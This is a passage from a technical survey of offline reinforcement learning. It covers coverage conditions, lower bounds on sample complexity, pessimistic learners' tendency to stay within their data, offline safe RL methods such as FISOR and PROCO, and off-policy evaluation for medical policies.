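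The proof depends on the penalty. Suppose that turning left at a junction leads to a street with a reward of 1. Turning right leads to a yard with two gates, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the log has no data on the gates. Both turns are worth 1 to a driver who knows which gate gives the reward. Without the penalty, the algorithm can't distinguish between the turns even with unlimited data on everything else, so it may turn right and then have to guess which gate to take.

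The penalty complicates the other requirements. The two classes must contain the solution to the penalised problem, which changes with α. In the basic version, the log must cover both the best policy for that problem and the best policy without the penalty. The algorithm also needs the behaviour policy, or an estimate of it obtained by cloning.

Zhan and colleagues' algorithm may also need a great deal of data. The number of transitions needed to come within ε of the best return grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the target error takes 64 times as much data, compared with 4 times for the pessimistic methods above. Their conditions are provably sufficient for learning with a reasonable amount of data, but the algorithm is not an obvious choice for a small log.

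### Competing with the best policy the data cover

A practitioner can't normally check single-policy coverage, because K(π*) depends on where the best policy goes. For a single decision, they can work out K for each action from the log, but not which action is best. In a longer task, even the K of a known policy depends on how the environment responds to it. If no courier crossed the bridge, the practitioner can't tell from the log whether the best route crosses it, or how often a robot on that route would visit the streets on the other side.

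Keeping the policy's actions close to the logged ones doesn't guarantee a small K either. If a policy is twice as likely as the couriers to make a certain turn at each of ten junctions, it follows that route 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often as they do. Jiang and Xie make this point about methods that penalise the ratio between the policy's action probabilities and the behaviour policy's.

A weaker guarantee still holds, because a* in the proof for a single decision can be any action, not just the best one. The learner is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as every policy that the data cover well, without having to know which policies those are. With the margins in the three-route example, the learner's choice can be at most 2 × 0.045 = 0.09 worse than route A, the couriers' usual route.

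Zhan and colleagues extended their algorithm to provide this kind of guarantee. The user sets a cap on K, such as 20, and the algorithm learns a policy that performs nearly as well as the best policy under the cap, given enough data. The guarantee holds even if the log does not cover a good policy, but the log must come from the behaviour policy's own trips and the two classes must contain the solution to the capped problem. A higher cap may admit a better policy, but approaching that policy's performance takes more data.

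A policy that produced the whole log has a K of 1, so there is always at least one covered policy to compete with. Jiang and Xie describe a variant that maximises the worst-case improvement over a chosen reference policy, such as a hospital's current practice. The learned policy is never worse on average than the reference, provided that the true environment is among the models the algorithm considers consistent with the log. The hospital could not fully verify that condition. If its physicians never tried the best treatment, matching the best policy in the records could still leave patients much worse off than they might have been.

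## Proofs that some problems cannot be learned efficiently offline

No algorithm can recover information that is missing from the log. The proof compares two worlds that differ only in that missing information. Suppose every courier in the log took the main road, which earns 0, and none took the alley behind the depot. In one world the alley is a short cut that earns 1, and in the other it ends in the canal and earns −1.

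Both worlds produce the same log, so an algorithm must behave the same way in both. If it takes the alley with probability p, it falls short of the best policy by 1 − p in the first world and by p in the second. These losses add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Logging more trips on the main road does not change this. A pessimistic learner sets p to 0, so it stays out of the canal but misses the whole reward of 1 if the alley is a short cut.

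*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar pair of worlds to explain why a learner needs more data when coverage is sparse. If the alley makes up one in 10,000 logged transitions, a learner needs 10,000 transitions on average to get one example of it.

Planning the data collection in advance may not help much. Suppose that a wrong exit ends the trip in the earlier town, which has ten junctions with four exits each. A live learner can find the right exit at each junction in turn, in at most 40 trips. A driver who picks exits at random gets through all ten junctions about once in a million trips. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that even the best logging policy chosen in advance can need about A^min(S−1, H) / ε² trips to come within ε of the best return,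 where A is the number of actions, S the number of states and H the number of steps.

### Well-spread features and errors that multiply

The log in each of these examples has an obvious gap, but other theorems concern logs that look good. With linear features, a varied log can partly make up for streets missing from it. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) showed in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that this can fail badly over several steps.

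"What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?" (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that every policy's Q-values are linear in d known features, and that the logged features vary as evenly as possible in all d directions. For a single decision, ordinary linear regression then needs only a modest amount of data. For a task with H steps, the paper proves that some problems require about (d/2)^H samples, ignoring constants, before any algorithm can reliably estimate a policy's value to within a constant error. With d = 10, that is about 9.8 million samples for H = 10 and about 95 trillion for H = 20.

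For d = 10, the hard problem has six squares at each step. The log covers five of them evenly and never contains the sixth. The features make the unlogged square's value equal to the sum of the five logged squares' equal values, divided by √5. Its value is therefore √5 ≈ 2.24 times each of theirs, and any error they share is multiplied by √5 too. One action in every logged square leads to the next step's unlogged square, so the enlarged error passes to all five logged squares one step earlier, where the features multiply it by √5 again. Over ten steps, the error grows by a factor of 5⁵ = 3,125.

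All the logged rewards are 0 until the last step, where each ordinary square gives either 1 or −1. In one world these final rewards average 0 and a trip from the unlogged square yields 0, while in the other they average 1/3,125 and the same trip yields 1. Telling the worlds apart means distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.016% of the time, which takes about 3,125² ≈ 9.8 million tosses. With a million tosses, the standard error of the average is 0.001. Working back to the start of the trip multiplies that error by 3,125, to about 3.1, which is too large to distinguish 0 from 1.

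Choosing a policy can be just as hard. If the robot can either accept a fixed reward of 0.5 or make this trip, it has to know which world it is in to choose the better option.

Wang and colleagues give two conditions that make efficient learning possible again. One is a form of completeness, which requires that the Bellman backup of any linear function, for the policy being evaluated, also be linear. The other is a small mismatch between the policy and the data. Their bound on the squared error multiplies together one mismatch factor for each step. Over ten steps, the product is 2.6 if each factor is 1.1 and 9.8 million if each is 5. A log that covered every square would also solve this particular problem, and collecting one is feasible because there are only 60 squares.

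### Full coverage and streets that no policy can reach

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, proved that data covering everything a policy can reach is not enough either. They assumed a concentrability coefficient K of at most 16 for every policy and a class of only two functions that always contains the true Q-function of every policy. The result confirmed a 2019 conjecture by Chen and Jiang.

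The construction works even with three steps. The robot can take the main road, which earns 0.375, or a ferry, which drops it at random on one of a huge number of side streets. A trip from one of these streets ends either at the hospital, for a reward of 1, or at an empty house, for 0. There are also side streets that the ferry doesn't reach, and a trip from one of those ends at a warehouse or the empty house. No policy can reach those other streets or the warehouse. The log contains transitions from both groups of streets, but not the warehouse's reward.

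| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of streets the ferry serves | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the hospital from a served street | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the warehouse from another street | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at the warehouse | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of taking the ferry | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The ferry is worse than the main road in World 1 and better in World 2. Yet in both worlds, one eighth of the logged transitions from side streets end at the hospital, three eighths at the warehouse and half at the empty house.

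To tell the worlds apart, the learner has to work out which streets the ferry serves. The log records ferry landings and onward trips as separate transitions, and with enough streets it will hardly ever contain the same street twice. The Q-functions don't help because all the side streets in a given world have the same value. Foster and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. This rate is slow, so for a trillion states the proof only rules out reliable learning from fewer than about 500 transitions. But the number of states has no limit, and a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms.

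Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage, meaning that the log includes states no policy can reach. Without those states, the learner could simply count how often trips from the side streets end at the hospital. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose data include times when it was on a shelf, which it could never reach by itself.

Completeness would make efficient learning possible, but this example does not satisfy it. Backing up World 1's Q-function with World 2's transitions gives 1/2 on the served streets and 1/6 on the others, so a complete class would need a different function for every possible set of served streets. A stricter coverage condition would also make efficient learning possible. It requires the log to give enough weight to every state that a transition can lead to, even if the transition starts from an unreachable state. The log would then have to include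 the warehouse, whose reward identifies the world.

A real courier's log can't contain streets that nobody can reach, so Foster and colleagues proved a second theorem for data that a policy could produce, mixed from different time steps. They replaced the warehouse with further layers of side streets, so that a policy reaches the final warehouse with a probability that halves with each layer. The log can then cover every policy well and still hardly ever contain the warehouse. The number of samples needed is at least about

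min(S^(1/3) / (log S)², 2^(K/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)))

With K = 640, the middle term is about a million.

### When complete trips help

Complete trips would solve the three-step ferry problem, since each would show the ferry, the street and the destination together. Jia and colleagues proved that complete trips don't help in general. They studied policy evaluation when the function class contains the Q-function of the policy being evaluated but not necessarily those of other policies. The number of complete trips required can grow exponentially with H, even with only two actions and with K growing no faster than about H³.

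*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) identifies a case where complete trajectories make efficient learning possible. If the Q-functions of all policies are linear in known features and the data cover all policies, the number of trajectories needed to learn a good policy no longer grows exponentially. The method uses backups over several steps to skip states where a one-step backup would not be linear, which is easy only if the data keep the steps of each trajectory together. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) extends the result to policy evaluation.

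The amount of data can be impractical even when it doesn't grow exponentially. Che gives d⁴H⁷K⁴/ε² as a sufficient number of trips, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For d = 10, H = 10, K = 16 and ε = 1, that is 6.6 quadrillion trips, far more than the 9.8 million from the exponential formula of Wang and colleagues for the same d and H.

### Knowing the values but not which policy is safe

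Completeness can also fail to rescue the learner when the log covers only the best policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, proved this for function classes that contain the best policy's Q-function but not necessarily those of other policies. (The pessimistic method with single-policy coverage that Jiang and Xie describe needs the Q-functions of all candidate policies.)

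In their example, two turns lead to different districts, and the best possible reward in each is 1. In the first district, the logged action earns 1. In the second, the logged action earns 0, and of two unlogged actions, one earns 1 and the other earns −2. The learner can know that the best possible reward is 1 in both districts without knowing which turn leads to the district where it can earn that reward safely.

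The turn to the safe district also gives a slightly higher immediate reward, by Δ on average, but detecting this difference takes about 1/Δ² samples, or 10,000 when Δ = 0.01. The only other way to identify the safe turn is to trace the streets in between, which takes about √S samples. Until it has enough data for either method, a learner that guesses the turn and keeps to logged actions loses at least 0.5 on average, however small Δ is.

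Learning becomes possible again if the best action in every state beats the alternatives by a clear margin, or if the objective includes a suitable penalty for departing from a reference policy. Adding the penalty, however, changes the problem the learner is solving.

### What live interaction adds

A live learner can solve several of these problems quickly. In the example from Wang and colleagues, it learns the answer from a single trip from the unlogged square, which earns either 0 or 1. In the three-step ferry problem, 100 rides are enough to tell an average of 0.25 from one of 0.5 with less than a 5% chance of error, regardless of the number of side streets.

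*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows that offline learning can be inefficient even when the log is chosen carefully. In its setting, someone who knows the class of problems, but not the specific problem, chooses in advance which state-action pairs to log. The learner then receives the exact rewards and transition probabilities for those pairs, as if it had unlimited data on each. Even when the best policy's Q-function is linear in known features, the number of pairs the log must include can grow exponentially with the number of features.

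In one hard problem, the robot can take a known action worth 0.5 or choose a direction in a space with d dimensions. In one world, none of these directions ever earns anything. In the other, directions very close to a secret one earn a reward, and the secret direction itself is worth 1 in total. There are too many possible secret directions to log them all. The probability of reaching a second state depends on how close the chosen direction is to the secret one, so an offline learner may be able to work out the secret direction from the log. But it can't try that direction to find out whether it earns a reward.

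An online learner can try d directions, work out the secret direction from the transition probabilities, and then try it, using d + 1 policies in total. With d = 21 and γ = 0.99, it needs 22 policies, while a log chosen in advance would need more than 200 billion different actions. This count assumes that the online learner also sees exact probabilities. In practice, it would have to repeat each trial. Offline learning would be feasible if completeness held. The proof also depends on tasks having no fixed end, because in a task with H steps, about dH well-chosen examples with exact feedback are enough.

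Online learning isn't always easier than offline learning. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if some dataset could cover all policies well, an online learner can explore efficiently under completeness without the dataset. This doesn't hold for single-policy coverage. A log of one good policy can be enough for an offline learner, but the existence of such a policy doesn't help an online learner find it, so an expert's log can save a great deal of exploration.

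### Whether practical tasks avoid the worst cases

These theorems prove that hard problems exist, not that they are common. Real tasks are not deliberately arranged so that errors multiply by √5 at every step, and ReBRAC-v2's OGBench scores show that current methods can learn many long tasks from fixed data. Foster and colleagues also point out that realizability and all-policy coverage are enough for efficient offline learning when every action has a fixed result. This condition holds, or nearly holds, in the usual walking benchmarks, but not in treating patients or driving in traffic.

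Some experiments suggest that errors also multiply in practice. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021) tested features from neural networks already trained on the same task. Errors still grew substantially, and learning was stable only when the data were very close to what the target policy would produce. These experiments predate the methods that now lead the benchmarks, so they don't show how often current methods fail.

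A user can't easily find out whether a particular task is one of the hard ones. Holding back part of the log as a test doesn't help, because the held-back data would look the same, or nearly the same, in both worlds. The conditions that make efficient learning possible mostly concern the environment and the best policy, which the user doesn't know.

In such problems, the missing information has to come from new interaction, unless someone already has it from another source. Without it, the robot can only keep to what its data covers, and may miss a large improvement. Getting the information doesn't require letting the policy explore freely. Zanette's learner can identify the one action it needs to observe, and an engineer could test that action under supervision. The test may still be dangerous. Riding the ferry a hundred times is harmless, but a single trial of the alley behind the depot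 could put the robot in the canal.

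## Whether a policy that stays within its data is safe

A policy that stays within its data may miss a better route, but a user who mainly wants to avoid accidents might accept that. If no courier in the training data ever fell into the canal, one might expect a robot that does only what the couriers did to avoid falling in too. The strongest evidence for this idea comes from experiments in which the learner received useless or misleading rewards.

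### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies offline, many of them on logs with false rewards. The false rewards were all zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. One task used a hopping robot whose true reward favours staying upright and moving forward, so the reversed reward penalises both.

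Pessimistic learners often did well even when trained with false rewards. ATAC, one such learner, trains its critic to give the policy the lowest values that still fit the logged data. On the hopping robot's medium dataset, it scored 84.8 with the true rewards, 94.0 with all rewards set to zero, 92.3 with random rewards and 91.5 with reversed rewards. Behaviour cloning scored 53.3. Episodes end when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. The logged episodes averaged 457 steps, while ATAC's averaged 808 with the true rewards and more than 997 with each of the false ones.

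Part of this advantage comes from the set-up. Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the robot fell, but only from the logs with false rewards. When they deleted them from the original log too, ATAC scored 88.1 with the true rewards and kept the robot up for 840 steps. They also chose the strength of the pessimism by running policies in the simulator and measuring their true scores, which a user with only the false rewards could not do.

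### Why pessimism keeps a policy inside its data

A sufficiently pessimistic learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover. Li and colleagues use this guarantee to prove that the learned policy doesn't often leave the data. The guarantee holds for every reward function that agrees with the log, since the log can't distinguish these functions. One of them gives a large penalty, −R, for every state-action pair outside the data. A covered policy never incurs this penalty, so a learned policy that often left the data would do much worse, contradicting the guarantee.

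Suppose that logged rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that γ = 0.9. A covered policy then has a return of at least −10. If the learned policy spends p steps outside the data on average, with later steps discounted, its return under the penalised rewards is at most 10 − Rp. If the guarantee allows a shortfall of 1, then

−10 − (10 − Rp) ≤ 1, so p ≤ 21/R

With R = 1,000, p is at most 0.021. This argument does not use the true rewards. The learner in effect maximises the logged reward while constrained to stay within the data, and a more pessimistic learner satisfies the guarantee for a larger R. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct, although the algorithm has no representation of survival.

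Staying within the data is useful only if the policies that can do so behave well. Li and colleagues show that they can, even when most of the logged behavior is bad. In a small grid world, an agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The log has 100 copies of the best route and 400 copies of a trip into the lava. Behavior cloning imitates the more common trip and earns −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration reaches the key and earns the maximum of 0.92, both with the true rewards and with each of three kinds of false rewards.

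This happens because a trip ends when the agent reaches the lava. The log therefore contains no actions from there, and the learner assigns the lowest possible value to what follows. The agent can stay at the key until time runs out, so going there is the only way to remain in the data for all 20 steps. Similarly, in the hopping robot's medium data, the longest episodes generally have the highest returns.

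The same effect appeared in robot-arm tasks. In peg insertion, cloning succeeded 58% of the time, ATAC with the true rewards 82%, and ATAC with reversed rewards 92%. Here the researchers had created the helpful bias themselves by ending each episode at success. In the original tasks, every episode lasts 500 steps whether or not it succeeds.

### Where the effect breaks down

False rewards did more damage when the data offered many ways to stay upright. On the hopping robot's medium-replay data, which come from many policies, ATAC's score fell from 101.5 with the true rewards to between 48.1 and 77.2 with false ones. A related algorithm, PSPI, scored only 31.0 with reversed rewards, although its robot never fell. The true reward includes a point for every step spent upright, so the robot probably earned most of its score by barely moving, which is safe but doesn't accomplish the task.

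For the simulated running robot, all episodes have the same length, so staying within the data doesn't favour the good episodes. On its medium-expert data, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true rewards and at most 46.4 with false ones, below cloning's 67.9. The choice of algorithm also mattered. On the two-legged walker's medium data, CQL's score dropped from 81.4 to 2.0 when all rewards were zero, and the robot fell after about 105 steps.

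More varied data can allow a better policy, but it can also make the result depend more on correct rewards. Li and colleagues recommend training on false rewards as a control experiment, because a high benchmark score may have little to do with the learner's ability to use rewards.

### The safety guarantee and a test of it

The proof implies that if the data distribution covers only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within it, a sufficiently pessimistic learner with enough data will visit only safe states with high probability. This holds even if the logged rewards are wrong. The people who produced the log need not have behaved safely, since the user can delete the unsafe states afterwards. Li and colleagues see this as a way to train a medical policy without first harming patients to obtain bad examples. Their analysis ignores the practical difficulty of finding a policy that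 stays within the data.

The condition applies to the distribution that produced the log, and a finite log may not reveal that distribution's dangers. Suppose the ice on the canal breaks on one crossing in a hundred. A log of 300 crossings has about a 5% chance of containing no accident, but the distribution still includes accidents. Careless filtering can make this worse. If the user deletes only the crossings on which the ice broke, the remaining log makes the canal look perfectly safe. To meet the condition, the user would have to delete every crossing.

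Li and colleagues tested the idea on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, simulated tasks in which a robot incurs a cost when it breaks a safety rule, such as by touching a hazard. They deleted every transition with a cost and ran ATAC and PSPI unchanged on the remaining data. A policy counted as safe if its average total cost per episode was at most 34.29. ATAC met this limit on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6. The best specialised method for each task, which had access to the cost labels, met it on 7.

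This is a good result for such a simple approach, but it falls far short of the guarantee. The lowest average cost on any task was about 17.5. On tasks where the robot has to circle within boundaries, costs reached six times the limit. Li and colleagues suspect that the circle datasets are hard to learn from, since the specialised methods struggled with them too. Either no safe policy could stay within the filtered data, or the learners failed to find one.

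### What a safe log can hide

Some logs are free of accidents because somebody intervened. Suppose a supervisor stops the robot whenever it approaches the canal too fast. The log will contain states near the bank but no falls. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of these states are safe at that moment but lead inevitably to an accident. A robot two metres from the bank that needs three metres to stop will end up in the water whatever it does, but the log doesn't distinguish that state from a harmless one.

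Li and colleagues, by contrast, count interventions among the sources of helpful bias. Both views can be right, depending on how the log represents the intervention. If the recording stops at the intervention and the learner assumes the worst about what follows, it will avoid the states that lead to interventions. If the learner treats the stop as an ordinary end of the trip, or if the recording continues through the supervisor's rescue, approaching the bank at speed will look harmless. Li and colleagues deleted the falls from their walking data for a similar reason. A recorded fall adds the fallen state to the data, so a policy could fall and still stay within the data.

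An action can also be common in the data and harmful. If physicians routinely give a drug whose side effects appear only after the records end, pessimism offers no protection, because it penalises actions with little data. Li and colleagues warn that offline learning may also preserve social biases in the logged data, and that new reward labels may not easily correct them.

A policy that imitates the log closely is therefore at best about as safe as the log, unless it has some other information about danger. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, prove a bound of this kind:

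cost of learned policy ≤ cost of behaviour policy + (c + γε) · √(2D) / (1 − γ)²

Here c is the largest cost of a single step, D is the upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, and ε is a correction for how their actions differ in long-term cost. With c = 1, γ = 0.99, D = 0.0002 and ε = 0, the second term is 200, although the total discounted cost can never exceed 100. A divergence of 0.0002 means that the two policies' probabilities for any set of actions differ by at most one percentage point. In a long task, this bound therefore gives no useful guarantee even for a policy that nearly copies the physicians' practice.

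Finally, the world may change after the data are collected. The experiments of Li and colleagues changed the rewards but not the environment. If the couriers rode only in summer and the robot's state doesn't include the temperature, an icy bridge in January will look the same to the robot as the bridge in the log, so the robot will cross it with no penalty for scarce data.

### Limits on average cost

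If the log records costs as well as rewards, the user can set an explicit limit on them. The usual objective is

maximise expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ l and a limit on divergence from the behaviour policy

Many methods combine return and cost into a single score, return − λ(cost − l), where l is the cost limit. The weight λ rises while the estimated cost is above l and falls while it is below. An offline learner must estimate the cost with a critic, which again introduces extrapolation error. If the critic underestimates the cost of an unseen action, the action looks safe and λ does not rise in response.

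*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents DSRL, the standard benchmark. It has more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks, including driving. The trajectories come from policies trained online under various cost limits, so the exploration again took place in a simulator. The benchmark divides a policy's total cost by the limit, and a policy meets the limit if this normalised cost is 1 or less.

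Cloning every trajectory gave an average normalised cost of 3.03 on the 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks. Cloning only the trajectories that met the cost limit reduced this to 0.75, but also reduced the average reward from 0.46 to 0.34. Across all 38 tasks, cloning only these trajectories met the limit on 31. Adding a cost term with an adjustable λ to BCQ and BEAR gave average costs of 3.29 and 2.70 on the Safety Gymnasium tasks.

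Another method, CPQ, treats unseen actions as unsafe. Its cost was 12.51 on one task with a simulated car, but close to zero on the driving tasks, where it also earned almost no reward. Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to inaccurate cost estimates, which make the policy take too many risks when they are too low and too few when they are too high.

The contents of the log also matter. Liu and colleagues removed the most rewarding of the low-cost trajectories, so that the highest rewards left in the data came with high costs. On one group of tasks, this usually raised the costs of the learned policies. Some methods also did much worse when the researchers relabelled a few dangerous trajectories as low-cost and rewarding, as if the agent had avoided harm by luck.

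### Limits in every state

A limit on average cost can hide a disaster. If 99 trips cost nothing and one costs 100, the average is 1. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, introduced a method called FISOR that instead aims for no violation in any state. They use a function h(s) that is positive in states that violate the rule and zero or negative elsewhere. Since some states are already doomed, FISOR first estimates which ones can still be saved:

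V(s) = the lowest value, over all policies, of the highest h reached from s onwards

Suppose h is minus the distance to the canal's edge, the robot needs three metres to stop, and the path is too narrow for it to turn. Two metres from the edge, h is −2 but V is +1, because even with full braking the robot ends up a metre past the edge. Five metres from the edge, V is −2 because the robot can stop two metres before it.

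FISOR learns these values with a backup that keeps the worst violation instead of adding up costs:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − γ)h(s) + γ · max{h(s), V(s′)}

FISOR fits V with an expectile, as IQL does, but weights it towards the lowest values. It then trains the policy by weighted behaviour cloning. In states where a violation can still be avoided, it discards logged actions with a positive Q and favours the most rewarding of the rest. In states where a violation is unavoidable, it ignores rewards and favours actions that keep the violation small.

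Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 DSRL tasks with a cost limit of 10 or 5, depending on the simulator. It was the only method in their comparison to meet the limit on every task. On the nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, its average normalised cost was 0.35, while cloning's was 6.05. However, FISOR aims for zero cost, and it achieved this, to two decimal places, on only 7 of the 26 tasks. On one task where a car pushes a box, its average cost was 8.9 per episode. On a swimming task, it had no cost but earned almost no reward.

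Without the rule for doomed states, the normalised cost on one car task rose from 0.58 to 6.53. But FISOR learns which states are doomed from a log that includes violations, and a log collected under careful supervision may contain none.

### Learning from data with few violations

Xue and colleagues deleted all the unsafe data from 17 Safety Gymnasium datasets and trained several methods on the rest. They also tested the methods with PROCO, an addition that supplies the missing information about danger. The safety limit was 10 per episode, and the table gives averages over the 17 tasks.

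| Method | Reward | Normalised cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

These results are strong evidence against relying on data without violations to make a policy safe. Cloning such data led to an average cost of about 44 per episode, and FISOR did worse, at about 107. Without unsafe examples, FISOR could not identify states from which a violation was unavoidable, so it optimized for reward. The filtered-data policies of Li and colleagues would not have met this limit either, since their lowest average cost was about 17.5.

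PROCO starts with a safety rule described in ordinary language, which a language model turns into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The language model is told to make the program stricter than the rule, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe. Xue and colleagues check the program against 100 unsafe examples per task and make sure it doesn't reject too much of the safe data. They then train a simulator on the logged data, simulate short trajectories from logged states with random noise added to the actions, and keep the trajectories that end in a violation. The learner can use these simulated violations to identify logged states from which a violation is unavoidable.

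The exploration thus takes place in a learned simulator, as in MOPO. However, the knowledge of what counts as danger comes from a written rule and a few real violations, not from the safe log. Safety worsened when Xue and colleagues removed the simulator, the instruction to be strict or the checks on the program.

PROCO made FISOR more cautious but lowered its average reward from 0.50 to 0.14. When Xue and colleagues put some of the unsafe data back, PROCO remained much safer than plain FISOR as long as such data were scarce. With all of it restored, choosing between the two meant trading safety against reward.

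PROCO's simulator also limits how far ahead the method can predict. On the navigation tasks, where the simulator was harder to learn, longer simulated rollouts made the policies somewhat less safe. States from which an accident is unavoidable are therefore hardest to recognise when the accident is many steps away.

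## Judging a policy before it acts, and the record in medicine

A hospital needs some evidence about a policy before using it to treat patients. Off-policy evaluation uses existing records to estimate how well the policy would perform. The records contain the results of the physicians' decisions, so the evidence is weakest where the policy would have chosen differently. Those are also the cases where it could do better or worse than the physicians did.

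### Why a held-out set is not enough

To test a classifier that finds tumours in scans, an engineer sets aside some labelled scans, runs the classifier on them and counts its errors. With 10,000 scans, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error rate within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. Jiang and Xie describe this guarantee as the foundation of supervised learning. The test works because the engineer can check any classifier's answers against the same labels.

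A treatment record doesn't label the correct treatment. If a physician gave fluids and the patient survived, the record doesn't show what another drug would have done. Counting how often the policy agrees with physicians would only measure how well it imitates them. The problem grows over several days of treatment, because a different first decision could have led to states that this patient never reached. Held-out records still guard against overfitting, but the engineer needs another method to estimate from them what would have happened under the policy.

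### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives more weight to the logged trips that the new policy would have been likely to produce. For a trip with H steps, the estimate is

[π(a₁ | s₁) / β(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H) / β(a_H | s_H)] × (return of the trip)

where π is the new policy and β the behaviour policy. The engineer averages this over all trips. If the couriers turned left at a junction 25% of the time and the new policy does so 50% of the time, a left turn there doubles a trip's weight. The average is unbiased if β gives some probability to every action that π might take, and it requires no model of the town.

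Because the ratios multiply, the estimate can vary widely from one log to another. Suppose the couriers chose at random between two exits at each of 20 junctions, and the new policy always turns left. Each left turn has a ratio of 2 and each right turn a ratio of 0, so a trip with 20 left turns has a weight of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 and every other trip has a weight of 0. A log of a million trips has a 39% chance of containing no trip with 20 left turns, and the estimate is then 0 regardless of the policy's true value. With one such trip, the estimate is 1.05 times that trip's return, and with two it is about twice as high.

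Jiang and Xie's error bound grows with √(Cᴴ/n), where C is the largest ratio at a single step and n is the number of trips. With C = 2, two extra steps cancel the benefit of four times as much data. The bound stays reasonable if C is close to 1. With C = 1.05, the largest weight after 20 steps is only 2.65, but such a policy hardly departs from the couriers' habits.

A hospital also has to estimate β, since physicians don't record the probabilities of their decisions. If each estimated probability is 10% too low, the importance weight over 20 steps is 8.2 times too large.

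Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trips. This keeps the estimate within the range of returns in the log and reduces its variance, at the cost of a bias that fades as data accumulate. It can still rest on very few cases. The usual warning sign is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If one patient in 1,000 has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 4.

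### Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimates

If all 20 junctions are really the same state, the left-turn problem is easy, because half the log shows what a left turn earns. Importance sampling can't use this fact because it treats every sequence of turns separately. Fitted Q-evaluation can. It works like fitted Q-iteration, except that it replaces the maximum over next actions with the action of the policy under evaluation:

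target = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

After enough rounds, the engineer averages the Q-values of the policy's first actions over the starting states. This method avoids multiplying importance weights, but it needs data that cover the policy's path and a function class that satisfies completeness. If the policy takes actions that are missing from the data, the evaluation has the same extrapolation error as the training. The engineer can't detect this error with held-out data, because those actions are missing there too.

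Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches. For a single decision, the estimate for each logged case is

V(s) + [π(a | s) / β(a | s)] · (r − Q(s, a))

where V(s) is the critic's value for the new policy in that state. Suppose 20% of the couriers took the canal path and the new policy always takes it. The critic values the path at 6, but those couriers earned 5 on average. Their trips have a weight of 5 and all others a weight of 0, so the average estimate is 6 + 0.2 × 5 × (5 − 6) = 5, which corrects the critic. The method is unbiased if β is right, and also if the critic is right. Jiang and Li extended it to several steps in 2016. A good critic leaves only small errors to correct, but over a long task the weights still multiply whatever error remains.

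### Changing behaviour only where the evidence is good

High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed in 2015, adds a safety test. The engineer splits the log, uses one part to choose a candidate policy, and uses the other to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return. The candidate replaces current practice only if this bound is higher than the current return. If 90% of patients survive now, and the estimate for the candidate is 92% with a margin of 3 points, the bound is 89%, so the hospital keeps its current practice.

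The test becomes unreliable if the engineer keeps trying policies until one passes. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a policy that is no better than current practice, 20 independent tests of such policies have a 64% chance of accepting at least one.

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes introduced in 2019, makes the decision separately for each state and action. If the data contain fewer examples of an action in a given state than a minimum set by the user, the new policy copies the behaviour policy's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the minimum.

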